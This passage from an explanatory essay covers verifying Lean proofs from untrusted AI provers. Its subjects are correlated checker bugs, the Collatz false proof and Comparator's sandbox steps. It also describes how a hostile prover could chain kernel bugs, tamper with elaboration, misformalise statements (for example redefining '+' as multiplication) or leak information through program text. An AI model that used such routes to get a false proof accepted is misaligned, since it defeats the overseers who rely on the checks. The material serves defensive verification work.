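or one in a million. A third checker of the same quality would reduce this to one in a billion.

Now suppose that for one bad proof in 10,000, some shared cause makes every checker accept it. Call this probability c, and let q be the probability that a checker accepts one of the other bad proofs for reasons of its own. Each checker still wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand overall, so

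c + (1 − c)q = 0.001,

which makes q about 0.0009. The probability that both checkers accept a bad proof is then

c + (1 − c)q² ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0000008 = 0.0001008.

The probability that both checkers err together is then about one in 9,900, roughly 100 times as high as before. The shared weakness causes only a tenth of each checker's errors, but over 99% of the errors they make together. Adding a third checker with the same weakness barely lowers the probability, which can't fall below one in 10,000.

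Different proof checkers can fail for the same reason. An inconsistent logic undermines every checker for it. A developer who translates an existing checker into another programming language may copy its bugs. Two developers working independently may overlook the same unusual case or rely on the same faulty arithmetic library.

### Programs that fail together

The classic evidence on whether separately written programs fail independently is an experiment published in 1986 by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson. At the time, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote on the outputs. In their calculations, they often assumed that the versions would fail independently.

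Knight and Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers make mistakes in handling the same inputs even if their code is different.

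Shared errors might be rarer among proof checkers, because most people who write them are more experienced than the students were, and the rules of a logic are more exact than most software specifications. Lean now has enough checkers to provide some evidence on this.

### The checkers available for Lean

Carneiro's Lean4Lean was the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official C++ kernel. Lean's slides from June 2026 list two more, nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, which has become the main alternative to the official kernel.

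The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs checkers on a shared set of tests. On 28 November 2026 it had 36 entries, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. There were 277 tests: 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 unusual cases where either answer is allowed.

The 36 entries are not all separate checkers. Some are the same program compiled in two ways, and the official kernel appears in both a stable and a nightly version. Con-leche, con-ron and con-agua are written in Lean, Rust and assembly language respectively, but they decline the same nine tests, so they probably share a design.

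Twenty-seven entries, including the official kernel, nanoda, nanobruijn and Lean4Lean, accepted none of the invalid proofs. This good result is weaker than it looks, because anyone can download the invalid proofs and fix a checker until it rejects them all.

The mistakes of the other nine entries are more informative. Between them they accepted 14 of the 97 invalid proofs. Seven of the 14 got past more than one entry, and one got past six. Judging by their names, those six entries are four programs, two of which appear in two versions. Taking one version of each, the four accepted 2, 2, 3 and 5 invalid proofs. If these mistakes had fallen at random among the 97 proofs, the chance that all four programs would share one is about

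97 × (2/97) × (2/97) × (3/97) × (5/97) = 60/97³,

or one in 15,000. This figure exaggerates the surprise somewhat, because it picks out the worst case after the fact. But it points the same way as Knight and Leveson's result. Four of the seven invalid proofs that got past several entries also have "nested" in their names, which suggests that nested inductive types are one of the places where developers tend to go wrong.

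Running several checkers takes little compute. To check all of Mathlib, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda 16, nanobruijn 13 and Lean4Lean 40. One newer checker needs about a minute.

The main drawback of requiring every checker to accept a proof is that more good proofs will be rejected. Lean4Lean wrongly rejected seven of the 150 valid tests. If five checkers each rejected 1% of good proofs independently, requiring all five to accept would reject about 5%. This seems acceptable for a sandboxed prover, since losing a good proof does much less harm than accepting a bad one. A disagreement between two checkers also gives developers a reason to look for a bug, and according to the June slides, it can expose bugs that neither checker would catch alone.

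### The Collatz "disproof"

In July 2026, two checkers accepted the same false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved the conjecture.

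On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote the verified checker Candle, published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. In a postmortem published on 1 August and quoted by Tildes, Leonardo de Moura said he found it surprising that two unrelated bugs were involved.

The official kernel did not check certain arguments in nested inductive types. The old version of nanoda did check them, but it did not verify the name of the record's type in expressions that extract a field from a record. The official kernel verified that name in the expressions it checked. The "disproof" passed both programs because it placed an invalid expression of this kind in an argument that the official kernel did not check.

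Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Someone who ran the latest nanoda on Kumar's file should therefore have seen it reject a proof that the official kernel accepted. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. If it had, it needed to find only one new bug. Public bug reports help developers, but a prover that can read them can also use them against operators who are slow to update.

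On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. This confirmed that the Collatz argument was not real mathematics. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and the developers released a corrected version of Lean the same day. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because Carneiro had ported its handling of inductive types from the official code.

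Lean's release notes advised people who check potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. They also promised investment in hardening, testing and more independent checkers. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as people keep both programs up to date. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 give some support for this, as they say that some of the soundness bugs fixed that summer could get past Comparator unless users also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

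This case was easier to spot because the file falsely claimed to disprove a famous conjecture, so people could ask for a numerical counterexample. If it had claimed to prove the conjecture, which many mathematicians expect to be true, there would have been no counterexample to ask for. A fake proof of a true statement also produces no contradiction to notice.

### Why a prover can combine separate bugs

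Hindustan Times gives the usual argument for cross-checking, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The official kernel and nanoda had different bugs in July, but one file could still exploit a bug in each.

If the bugs in two checkers are rare and unrelated, an honest user's proof will almost never trigger both by accident. But a prover that searches for a proof that does needs only one to exist. In the Collatz case one did, because the official kernel ignored part of the proof, so whoever wrote it could fill that part with whatever the other checker would accept.

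Each new checker therefore adds to the work of a deliberate attack instead of multiplying it, so the work grows much more slowly than in the first calculation. Someone who submitted random bad proofs would need about a thousand tries to get past one checker and a million to get past two with independent errors. But if a capable prover needs a month to find an exploitable bug in each checker, it can find both bugs in two months, and then needs some extra time to combine them.

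Some bugs can't be combined, because the exploit for one checker may need a definition that another always rejects. The prover then has to find a different bug. An additional checker also helps a great deal if it has no bug that the prover can find. If each of five checkers independently has a 50% chance of containing such a bug, the chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five do is about 59%.

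The higher figure may be more accurate for a strong prover. Stérin's AI-assisted search found bugs in both nanoda and Lean4Lean in March 2026, and at least one bug was found in the official kernel that summer. Requiring several checkers still makes a false proof harder to produce but can't rule one out.

Running Lean4Lean alongside the official kernel adds relatively little because Lean4Lean follows the same code. A checker written independently, with a different design, adds more. A checker with a formal proof of correctness also adds more, because its remaining weaknesses are more likely to be in the definitions and assumptions of that proof than in a forgotten check.

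The operators could also keep one checker secret so that the prover cannot test exploits on it first. If they write another checker after the prover has submitted its proof, the prover has to guess what mistakes that checker will contain. It might still guess correctly, since developers tend to make mistakes in the same places, but it would have only one try.

### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

A much larger test began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. If true, this limits how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed.

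Alpöge published 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the surrounding mathematics. No one, including Alpöge, understood the whole proof well enough to vouch for it, so confidence in it depended on the checkers.

The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the proof and the statement as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities used Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and other tools written in different programming languages. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. The table combines these accounts.

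| Checker | Language | Result on the Riemann proof | Relation to the other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Accepted every file; two further checks were still running on 22 November | The reference version |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the full export | Written separately |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation | Follows the official kernel closely |
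| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the full export | Has a formal proof of correctness |
| con-ron | Rust | Accepted | Has a formal proof of correctness, and probably shares con-leche's design |

Mint says the correctness proofs establish that con-leche and con-ron cannot accept an incorrect proof. The correctness proofs were meant to address worries about flaws in Lean's logic itself, which running more ordinary checkers would not do. But any such proof has to assume more than the logic can prove. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* says nanoda also has a correctness proof, but the joint statement, as Mint reports it, names only con-leche and con-ron.

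These accounts don't give the results of the official kernel's check of the full export or of an end-to-end check. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that neither had finished as of 22 November. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* says that all the kernels accepted the proof, but not whether that includes these two checks. A failure would be surprising, because the official kernel had already accepted each file separately.

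Several checkers are very good protection against accidents in a proof of this size. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). If one declaration in 100 million triggered a bug in some checker, a proof this long would have about a 1.5% chance of containing one. The bug would spoil the result only if the other checkers also went wrong on the same declaration. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the probability of something strange at "approximately zero".

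The checkers give weaker protection against a deliberate fake, although there is no sign of one here. The five that accepted the proof count as perhaps three independent checkers, because Lean4Lean resembles the official kernel and con-ron resembles con-leche. A false proof would need an exploit that works on the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche. Kumar's file got past two programs, and each of these three had been through a summer of bug fixes or had a correctness proof. All of these checkers were probably available before 20 November, so someone planning a fake could have tested it on them first.

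Publishing the proof file helps because the file stays fixed while people continue to write and repair checkers. If the proof relies on a checker bug that nobody has found yet, a later version of the checker may reject it. Each new checker that accepts the file adds some confidence, particularly if its author wrote it from scratch.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. In late November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

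## Getting a proof from the sandbox to the checker safely

Running several checkers on a proof achieves little if the prover can tamper with the checkers or swap the statement before they run. A prover can attempt both in Lean, because proofs usually arrive as source text and Lean has to run parts of that text to construct the proof. A sound kernel doesn't prevent this, because it checks only the definitions and proofs it receives, which the prover's code may have changed.

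### A Lean file is also a program

Elaboration can run arbitrary code because Lean lets users add their own notation, proof procedures and commands. This code runs in the same process as the kernel, so the two share memory.

Hostile code could change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem, so that the screen shows one statement while the kernel checks another. It could also add a theorem to Lean's record of accepted results without sending it to the kernel, or alter Lean itself. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) proposed an official tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. In the discussion that followed, Niels Voss warned that a Lean file could install a virus that makes Lean accept certain proofs from then on. For the most extreme cases, he wanted a separate trusted machine to check the finished proof. He also recalled a suggestion to think of Lean as a proof compiler, which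 turns source text into a proof for another program to check.

Lean's developers now give similar advice. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a proof attempt "honest" if its author wants a valid proof, even if the code has bugs, and "malicious" if the code is written to mislead the user or exploit the system. It treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This rule is sensible even when the prover's developers mean well, since training can inadvertently teach a model to exploit a flaw.

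### How Comparator works

For high-risk cases, among which the developers list "unaligned AI", they recommend Comparator. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, the organisation that develops Lean wrote it for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematical problems. Suppose people want a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The process has seven steps:

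1. People write the theorem in a file called the challenge, with "sorry" in place of the proof. They also write a settings file that names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms. This stops the prover from choosing an easier question.
2. Comparator compiles the challenge and exports it before it compiles the prover's file, called the solution. Code in the solution therefore runs too late to change the exported statement.
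3. Comparator compiles the solution inside landrun, a sandboxing tool for Linux. The solution's code can write only to the project's build folder and to the folder that Linux uses for devices. This stops it from overwriting Lean or the settings file.
4. A program called *lean4export* turns the compiled solution into a proof export. It runs in a stricter sandbox that can't write to the build folder. After this step, none of the prover's code needs to run again.
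5. Comparator checks that the theorem in the solution has the same statement as the one in the challenge, and that every definition used in the statement is also the same. If the solution had redefined "prime" to mean "odd", Comparator would reject it here.
6. Comparator lists the axioms that the proof uses and rejects any that people did not permit. This catches both invented axioms and unfinished proofs, because Lean treats "sorry" as an axiom.
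7. Comparator sends everything in the solution's export through a fresh copy of Lean's kernel. This catches any theorem that the prover's code had slipped into Lean's records without a check. If the user has turned on nanoda, that checker has to accept the export too.

The settings file usually permits Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, the axioms are that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that one can treat related objects as equal by grouping them together, and that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection.

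The order of the steps protects the challenge only if nobody has compiled the solution on that machine before. If someone has, the solution's code may already have edited the challenge. Comparator's operators also have to trust every file the challenge imports, and they must not run Comparator from a privileged account.

Landrun protects files from changes but lets the solution's code read the whole file system, so the machine that compiles a hostile solution should contain no sensitive data.

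In the last step, the kernel runs in the same process as Comparator. The developers consider this safe because the worst outcome should be that the kernel accepts a bad proof, and an exploit that caused this would also work on a kernel in a separate process. This is probably right for mistakes in the kernel's rules but seems less certain for memory errors. The overflowing counter in Lean's runtime led to a memory error, and attackers can sometimes use such errors to run their own code. A cautious operator could run Comparator on a dedicated machine and wipe it after each proof.

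Comparator also accepts challenges in which the prover has to supply a definition as well as a proof. For example, someone who wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true could ask for a statement X and a proof that X is equivalent to the hypothesis, hoping that X will be "True" or "False". But the prover could give the Riemann Hypothesis itself as X, since any statement is equivalent to itself. The developers therefore require a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person. If nobody is supposed to read the prover's output, it is simpler to avoid such challenges and ask separately for a proof and a disproof.

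### What weaker checks leave out

Most Lean users rely on quicker checks. The table gives the main ones, in roughly increasing order of strength.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Successful build | Lean's kernel accepted a proof based on the imported files | Unfinished proofs and extra axioms in those files, and interference by the prover's code |
| List of axioms | The theorem and everything it depends on use only the listed axioms | Code that changes Lean's records, the printed list or the meaning of the statement |
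| lean4checker | The kernel accepts the stored definitions and proofs when it checks them again | Whether the intended theorem is among them, malformed compiled files, and harm done during compilation |
| SafeVerify | The theorems match a target file, pass the kernel again and use only the standard axioms | By default, the imported files, and harm done during compilation |
| Comparator | The theorem matches the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and passes a fresh kernel | A wrong challenge, a flaw in the sandbox, and a bug shared by all the checkers used |

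These checks are useful for honest work. For instance, *lean4checker* catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of accepted theorems when it processes several proofs at once. The Lean developers recommend running it routinely, partly to deter simple attacks. But it has no separate copy of the intended theorem to compare with. Rute pointed out that it would not have been enough to catch the faulty DeepSeek proof, because it doesn't check that the theorem exists.

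SafeVerify, the program by GasStationManager that Fomin adopted for his bounties, does make this comparison. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, it takes two compiled files, one with the target and one with the submission. The user has to compile the submission first, and the page suggests doing so in a sandbox. SafeVerify can't easily detect some keywords that substitute other code when a program runs, which matters most to people who want to run a verified program as well as trust a theorem about it.

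Rute wanted an official tool to do this job, and wanted any wrong acceptance treated as seriously as a kernel bug. The developers created Comparator's repository a month after his proposal. Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* (2025) preserves an early version of its instructions, with a warning that nobody had independently tested its resistance to malicious input. Other projects have since adopted it, including one described in Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* that marks students' coursework and uses Comparator to confirm its verdicts.

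The main objection to thorough checks is that they take too long. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, replied to Rute that rechecking everything suits high-profile results but not AI training, where a model submits huge numbers of attempts. Axiom Math's *verify proof* describes a service that trusts Lean's own process so that it can check many proofs quickly. Axiom says that a creative adversary could exploit this. It doesn't expect to fix the problem, and directs people with untrusted code to slower tools. A sandboxed prover that submits one important proof a day has plenty of time for the slower check.

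### Why the proof should be an inert file

Much of Comparator's protection comes from converting the compiled solution into a plain text file. Lean stores compiled source files as binary ".olean" files. To load one quickly, Lean places its contents directly into memory and follows the memory addresses they contain. This is safe if Lean wrote the file, but a hostile author could fill it with false addresses. Comparator therefore generally avoids loading such files, whereas lean4checker assumes they are well-formed.

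A proof export contains numbered entries, each built from earlier ones. Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4* describes an older version of the format, in which three short lines are enough to express "the second part of the pair x":

- `1 #NS 0 Prod` makes name 1 "Prod", Lean's name for the type of pairs.
- `0 #EV 0` makes expression 0 the variable x.
- `1 #EJ 1 1 0` makes expression 1 a part of expression 0. The three numbers after `#EJ` give the type (name 1), the position of the part (1, counting from 0) and the expression it comes from (expression 0).

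The program that reads such a file, called a *parser*, has to recognise a few entry types and confirm that each number refers to an existing entry. Current exports use JSON, a common text format for data, with one record per line. Each extra feature in a file format requires more parser code, and a hostile prover controls all of that code's input. If the format is simple, one person can read and test the whole parser, and others can write their own.

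An export can also include facts that the checker could derive itself, such as the rules for computing with a type's induction principle. Accepting these facts unchecked means trusting more of the export. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* describes an independent checker in Rust that rederives some of them.

*Export format*, part of an online guide to checking Lean proofs, calls an export "a complete exit from the Lean ecosystem". Nobody has to trust the program that wrote the export, because the external checker examines it and prints the theorems back in readable form. Comparator, though, compares two exports from the same program, so the comparison would still succeed if lean4export distorted the challenge and the solution in the same way. Someone could detect this by reading the challenge as printed by an independent checker.

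This suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the prover compiles its own proof inside the sandbox and sends out only the export. The operators would never run the prover's source code, so they wouldn't need landrun to contain it. Comparator already allows something close to this. If the operators obtain a compiled solution from elsewhere, Comparator doesn't compile it again, although lean4export still has to read the binary file.

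Checking a proof in the prover's own process is faster and more convenient, but it lets the prover's code attack the kernel's memory, the program that displays the result, and everything between them. If the checker receives only an exported proof file, the prover can attack the parser and the kernel only through the file's contents. That still leaves a good deal to attack, because an exported file can still trigger some of the kernel bugs listed in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026).

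### What lies below the kernel

Even with a correct kernel and an inert file, the result depends on the rest of the trusted base: Lean's runtime and its library for large numbers, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. A fault in any of these could make a correct algorithm give a wrong answer.

Compiled code creates a risk in Lean because some proofs can use its results directly. Lean's developers have replaced many library definitions with faster code that is supposed to give the same answers. Voss estimated that there were hundreds of these replacements and thought it very unlikely that all were correct. He added that Lean does not track them as it tracks axioms.

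The string-handling defect that Trail of Bits disclosed in September 2026 was a mismatch of this kind, outside the kernel. For certain extreme inputs, the compiled code gave a different answer from the definition used in proofs, so a proof that relied on both could reach a contradiction. Comparator would have rejected such a proof under its usual settings because the list of axioms included an extra entry for the compiled calculation. The developers fixed the related memory error within about three hours of the report and the mismatch within five days.

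An independent checker can help with these lower layers too. The overflowing counter did not affect nanoda because nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime library. A second checker written in Lean would have used the same library and might have had the same fault.

Landrun depends on the operating system to keep programs apart. The command that Comparator's developers recommend works around a vulnerability in landrun that Linux 7.1 will fix. Hardware can also fail. A random memory error is unlikely to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and repeating the check on another machine makes this even less likely, but a design flaw shared by both processors could affect both runs.

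Finally, the operators need to know they are running the checker they chose. An attacker who can replace the download doesn't need to find a bug in the kernel. According to the setup instructions for one of Lean's benchmarks on Reservoir, the benchmark's maintainers pin landrun, lean4export and Comparator to exact source versions. They warn that landrun's version label is unreliable and that its numbered releases up to 0.1.15 lack fixes Comparator needs. The operators also need to trust any compiled copy of Mathlib they download, because a tampered copy could change the definitions used in the challenge.

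Pinning the version prevents an unnoticed replacement, but it also keeps old bugs in place. Operators therefore have to update deliberately, and lean4export has to be compatible with the version of Lean they use. An operator who pinned Lean's version in June 2026 and never updated it would have missed several soundness fixes that summer.

### Limits on time, memory and recursion

A proof with a harmless conclusion can still stop the checker from working. Lean's logic allows calculations that never finish, and others that finish only after using an enormous amount of memory. For example, 2 to the power 2⁴⁰ takes only a few symbols to write, but it has about 1.1 trillion binary digits, which would fill 137 gigabytes. Since September, Lean's kernel has refused to calculate whole numbers larger than 128 megabytes, or about a billion binary digits, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean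 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026). Users can raise this limit with a setting outside the proof, so the operators must make sure the prover can't change that setting.

Recursion depth needs its own limit. A kernel checks an expression by checking its parts, then the parts of those parts, and so on. Each level uses some of the stack, a reserved area of memory, so a deeply nested expression can exhaust the stack and crash the program. Until August, Lean's kernel stopped at a depth that depended on the size of the stack, so one computer might accept a proof that another rejected. Lean 4.33.0 replaced this with a fixed depth limit, which gives the same result on every machine. A Lean source file can include a command that raises the limit for that file, but an export contains no commands, so the operators can choose the limit.

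Time limits are harder to make consistent, because the same check takes longer on a slower or busier computer. Counting the checker's steps, as Keel does, avoids this. If a checker has no step limit, the operators can set a generous time limit and have the operating system stop the checker when the time runs out. They should treat a crash, a timeout or an unsupported feature as a rejection. Otherwise, a program that only looks for error messages might accept a proof when the checker stopped early without reporting an error.

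A memory or time limit that is too low rejects good proofs. An example for Axiom Math's *comparator*, the slower service from the same provider, sets limits of 4,096 megabytes and 120 seconds. That may be plenty for a competition problem, but kiota needs 36.8 minutes and 6.3 gigabytes to check Mathlib. Long AI-written proofs may need far more.

Memory limits can also block some attacks. A limit of 16 gigabytes would have prevented the attack on Lean's overflowing counter, which needed at least 18. If a proof is too large to check within the limit, the operators can ask the prover to split it into lemmas, which the checker can process separately.

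## What an accepted proof does and does not say

If several up-to-date checkers accept a proof, and the prover had no chance to tamper with any of them, the operators know that a particular formal statement follows from the permitted axioms. They still don't know whether it is the statement they had in mind. The fourth premise of the argument for putting a prover behind a checker is that the two statements match, and this can be false even when every program works correctly.

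### How "1 + 0 = 0" becomes provable

When Rute proposed a better Lean checker, he gave an example that needs only two lines of code:

- `local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := Nat.mul`
- `theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl`

The plus sign has no fixed meaning in Lean. During elaboration, Lean looks up an *instance*, a record of what addition means for a given type of number, and normally picks the most recent one. The first line adds an instance for natural numbers that uses multiplication. The second line states the theorem and proves it with `rfl`, which makes Lean calculate both sides and compare them. The kernel therefore checks the claim that 1 × 0 = 0 and correctly accepts it. When Lean displays the theorem, it shows the multiplication as a plus sign.

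According to Rute, this file compiles, passes lean4checker and shows nothing unusual in its list of axioms. Anyone would notice that "1 + 0 = 0" is wrong, but no one would see the same trick in "2 + 2 = 4", which is true for both addition and multiplication. The trick would also be hard to notice in a specialised definition that few readers know by heart.

Rute's remedy is to write a reference statement independently of the proof, test it extensively and, ideally, inspect it in the low-level form that the kernel receives. Comparator would reject his example because the plus sign in the challenge still means addition. But acceptance by Comparator only establishes that the prover proved the statement in the challenge, and the people who wrote the challenge may have made a mistake.

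### When people ask the wrong question

Buzzard's slip made Fermat's Last Theorem false, but a misformalisation can also make a statement far too easy to prove. Consider the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number N there is a number p such that

p > N, **and** p and p + 2 are both prime.

Someone might instead write that for every N there is a p such that

**if** p > N, **then** p and p + 2 are both prime.

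Nobody has proved the first version, but the second has a one-line proof, which takes p = 0. No natural number N is less than 0, so the condition is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A sound checker will accept this proof, even though the statement looks at a glance like a famous open problem.

A person who forgets Lean's conventions can also write a formula that looks exactly like the one in a textbook but means something else. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by 0 gives 0.

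The operators can use the prover to test a statement before they rely on it. They can ask it to prove simple facts that ought to follow, such as that their definition of "prime" includes 7 and excludes 9. They can also have two people formalise the problem separately and ask the prover to show that the two versions are equivalent. In the twin prime example, the faulty version is provable, so a proof of equivalence would also prove the conjecture. The prover would probably fail, which would give people a reason to look for the mistake. This test does not help if both people misunderstood the problem in the same way.

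### When the display is wrong

In 2012 Freek Wiedijk introduced the term *Pollack-inconsistency* for a mismatch between what a system has proved and what it prints. He named it after Randy Pollack, who had written about how to believe a machine-checked proof. In a Pollack-inconsistent system, someone can copy a theorem from the screen, enter it again, and get a different statement, which may be false. The kernel can still be sound, because it never uses the printed text.

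A printed theorem can be misleading when a variable has a name like "!y. y", as in Adams's HOL Light example, or when two variables share a name but differ in type, as in Harrison's renaming example. If the system doesn't print types, a function that takes one variable named x and returns the other looks like it returns its input unchanged.

Adams designed HOL Zero to avoid such problems. It labels a variable with its type wherever the printed text would otherwise be ambiguous, but uses as few labels as possible to keep the text readable. He also had to adapt the procedure that works out missing types so that the system could read such statements back correctly.

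A program can test for this kind of mismatch by printing each theorem, reading the text back in a fresh file and comparing the two versions. The file should be fresh because the plus sign still means multiplication in Rute's original file, so "1 + 0 = 0" would pass the test there.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

In September 2026 a much larger proof raised the same question about meaning. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is a *blowup*, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that a blowup can happen in a fluid that starts at rest. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify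 a Lean version.

People argued about whether the proof is valid and whether the statement it proves is the original problem, two questions that are easy to confuse.

There is good evidence that the Lean proof is valid. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said in an interview with Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that members of the community had run the proof's hundreds of thousands of lines through checkers they had built themselves, and that it had passed. He is not a neutral source, but OpenAI published the files, so anyone can repeat the test.

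The magazine added that people were still debating whether the proof answers the original question, mainly because an outside force acts on the fluid in OpenAI's proof. Clay's official statement offers four routes to the prize, and the two that involve a breakdown allow an outside force, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. OpenAI says it has established both. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treated it as an open question whether such a blowup satisfies Clay's formulation, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. That decision is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI says it released the result to report on the progress of its models.

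The force matters in another way, because a small slip in formalising it would make the theorem trivial. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the outside force, together with a condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. Suppose the formal statement put no conditions on f. Anyone could then choose an incompressible flow u that blows up, set p to 0, and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. The difficulty lies in keeping f smooth while u grows without limit, which requires the large terms in the equation to cancel very precisely. If the Lean statement left out this one condition, the proof would still compile but would establish almost nothing. Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, although this is far less work than reading the whole proof.

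Reviewers had an easier starting point for the Riemann Hypothesis because Mathlib already had a formal statement of it. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched that statement.

By early December 2026, the argument over the outside force had largely gone in OpenAI's favor. Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem, is about as well placed as anyone to say what it was meant to ask, and he told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The institute was more careful. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled", and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) explained that its rules require both correctness and the broad acceptance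 that comes from understanding. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, adds that people had not yet verified OpenAI's solution with as much confidence as the Riemann proof.

OpenAI's theorem leaves open whether a blowup can happen without any outside force, which many people would also like to know. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times reports that they had not yet released a data file needed to check a key step.

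### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

OpenAI published an ordinary mathematical paper alongside the Lean proof, but Lean did not check the paper's argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean proof also uses a different formula to bound the effect of the pressure, and derives it by a different method.

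Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean proof shows the theorem is correct, but they argue that Lean's acceptance gives no assurance about the paper's own reasoning. They don't claim that the paper contains an error.

An error in a proof can disappear when an AI model translates the proof into Lean. In one example, GPT-6 Astra was given a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it has a strong incentive to repair or replace a faulty argument.

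Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can do it in every case. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out careful people getting one short statement right.

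If a sandboxed prover sends out an explanation with its proof, the checker gives people no reason to believe the explanation. They should read it as sceptically as anything else an untrusted system writes.

### Programs that come with a proof

Proved theorems can also be about things that people want to use. A prover could supply a program together with a proof that the program meets a *specification*, a formal description of what it must and must not do. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, trace this idea, *proof-carrying code*, to George Necula's 1998 thesis. In outline, it works as follows:

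1. The people who will run the program write a safety policy, for example that it must never read memory outside its own area.
2. The untrusted author sends a program and a proof that it follows the policy.
3. Trusted software calculates, from the program and the policy, the exact formula that the proof has to establish.
4. A checker compares the proof with this formula, and the computer runs the program only if the proof passes.

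Suppose a program reads item number i from a list of ten items, numbered 0 to 9. The formula includes the condition that i is between 0 and 9 whenever the computer reaches that instruction. If someone later changes the program so that i can be 10, the trusted software will calculate a false formula, which the old proof does not prove. BCF, the Linux framework for which Cai and colleagues built Keel, works the same way. The proof limits what the program does when it runs, but not what information the program's text might carry out of the sandbox.

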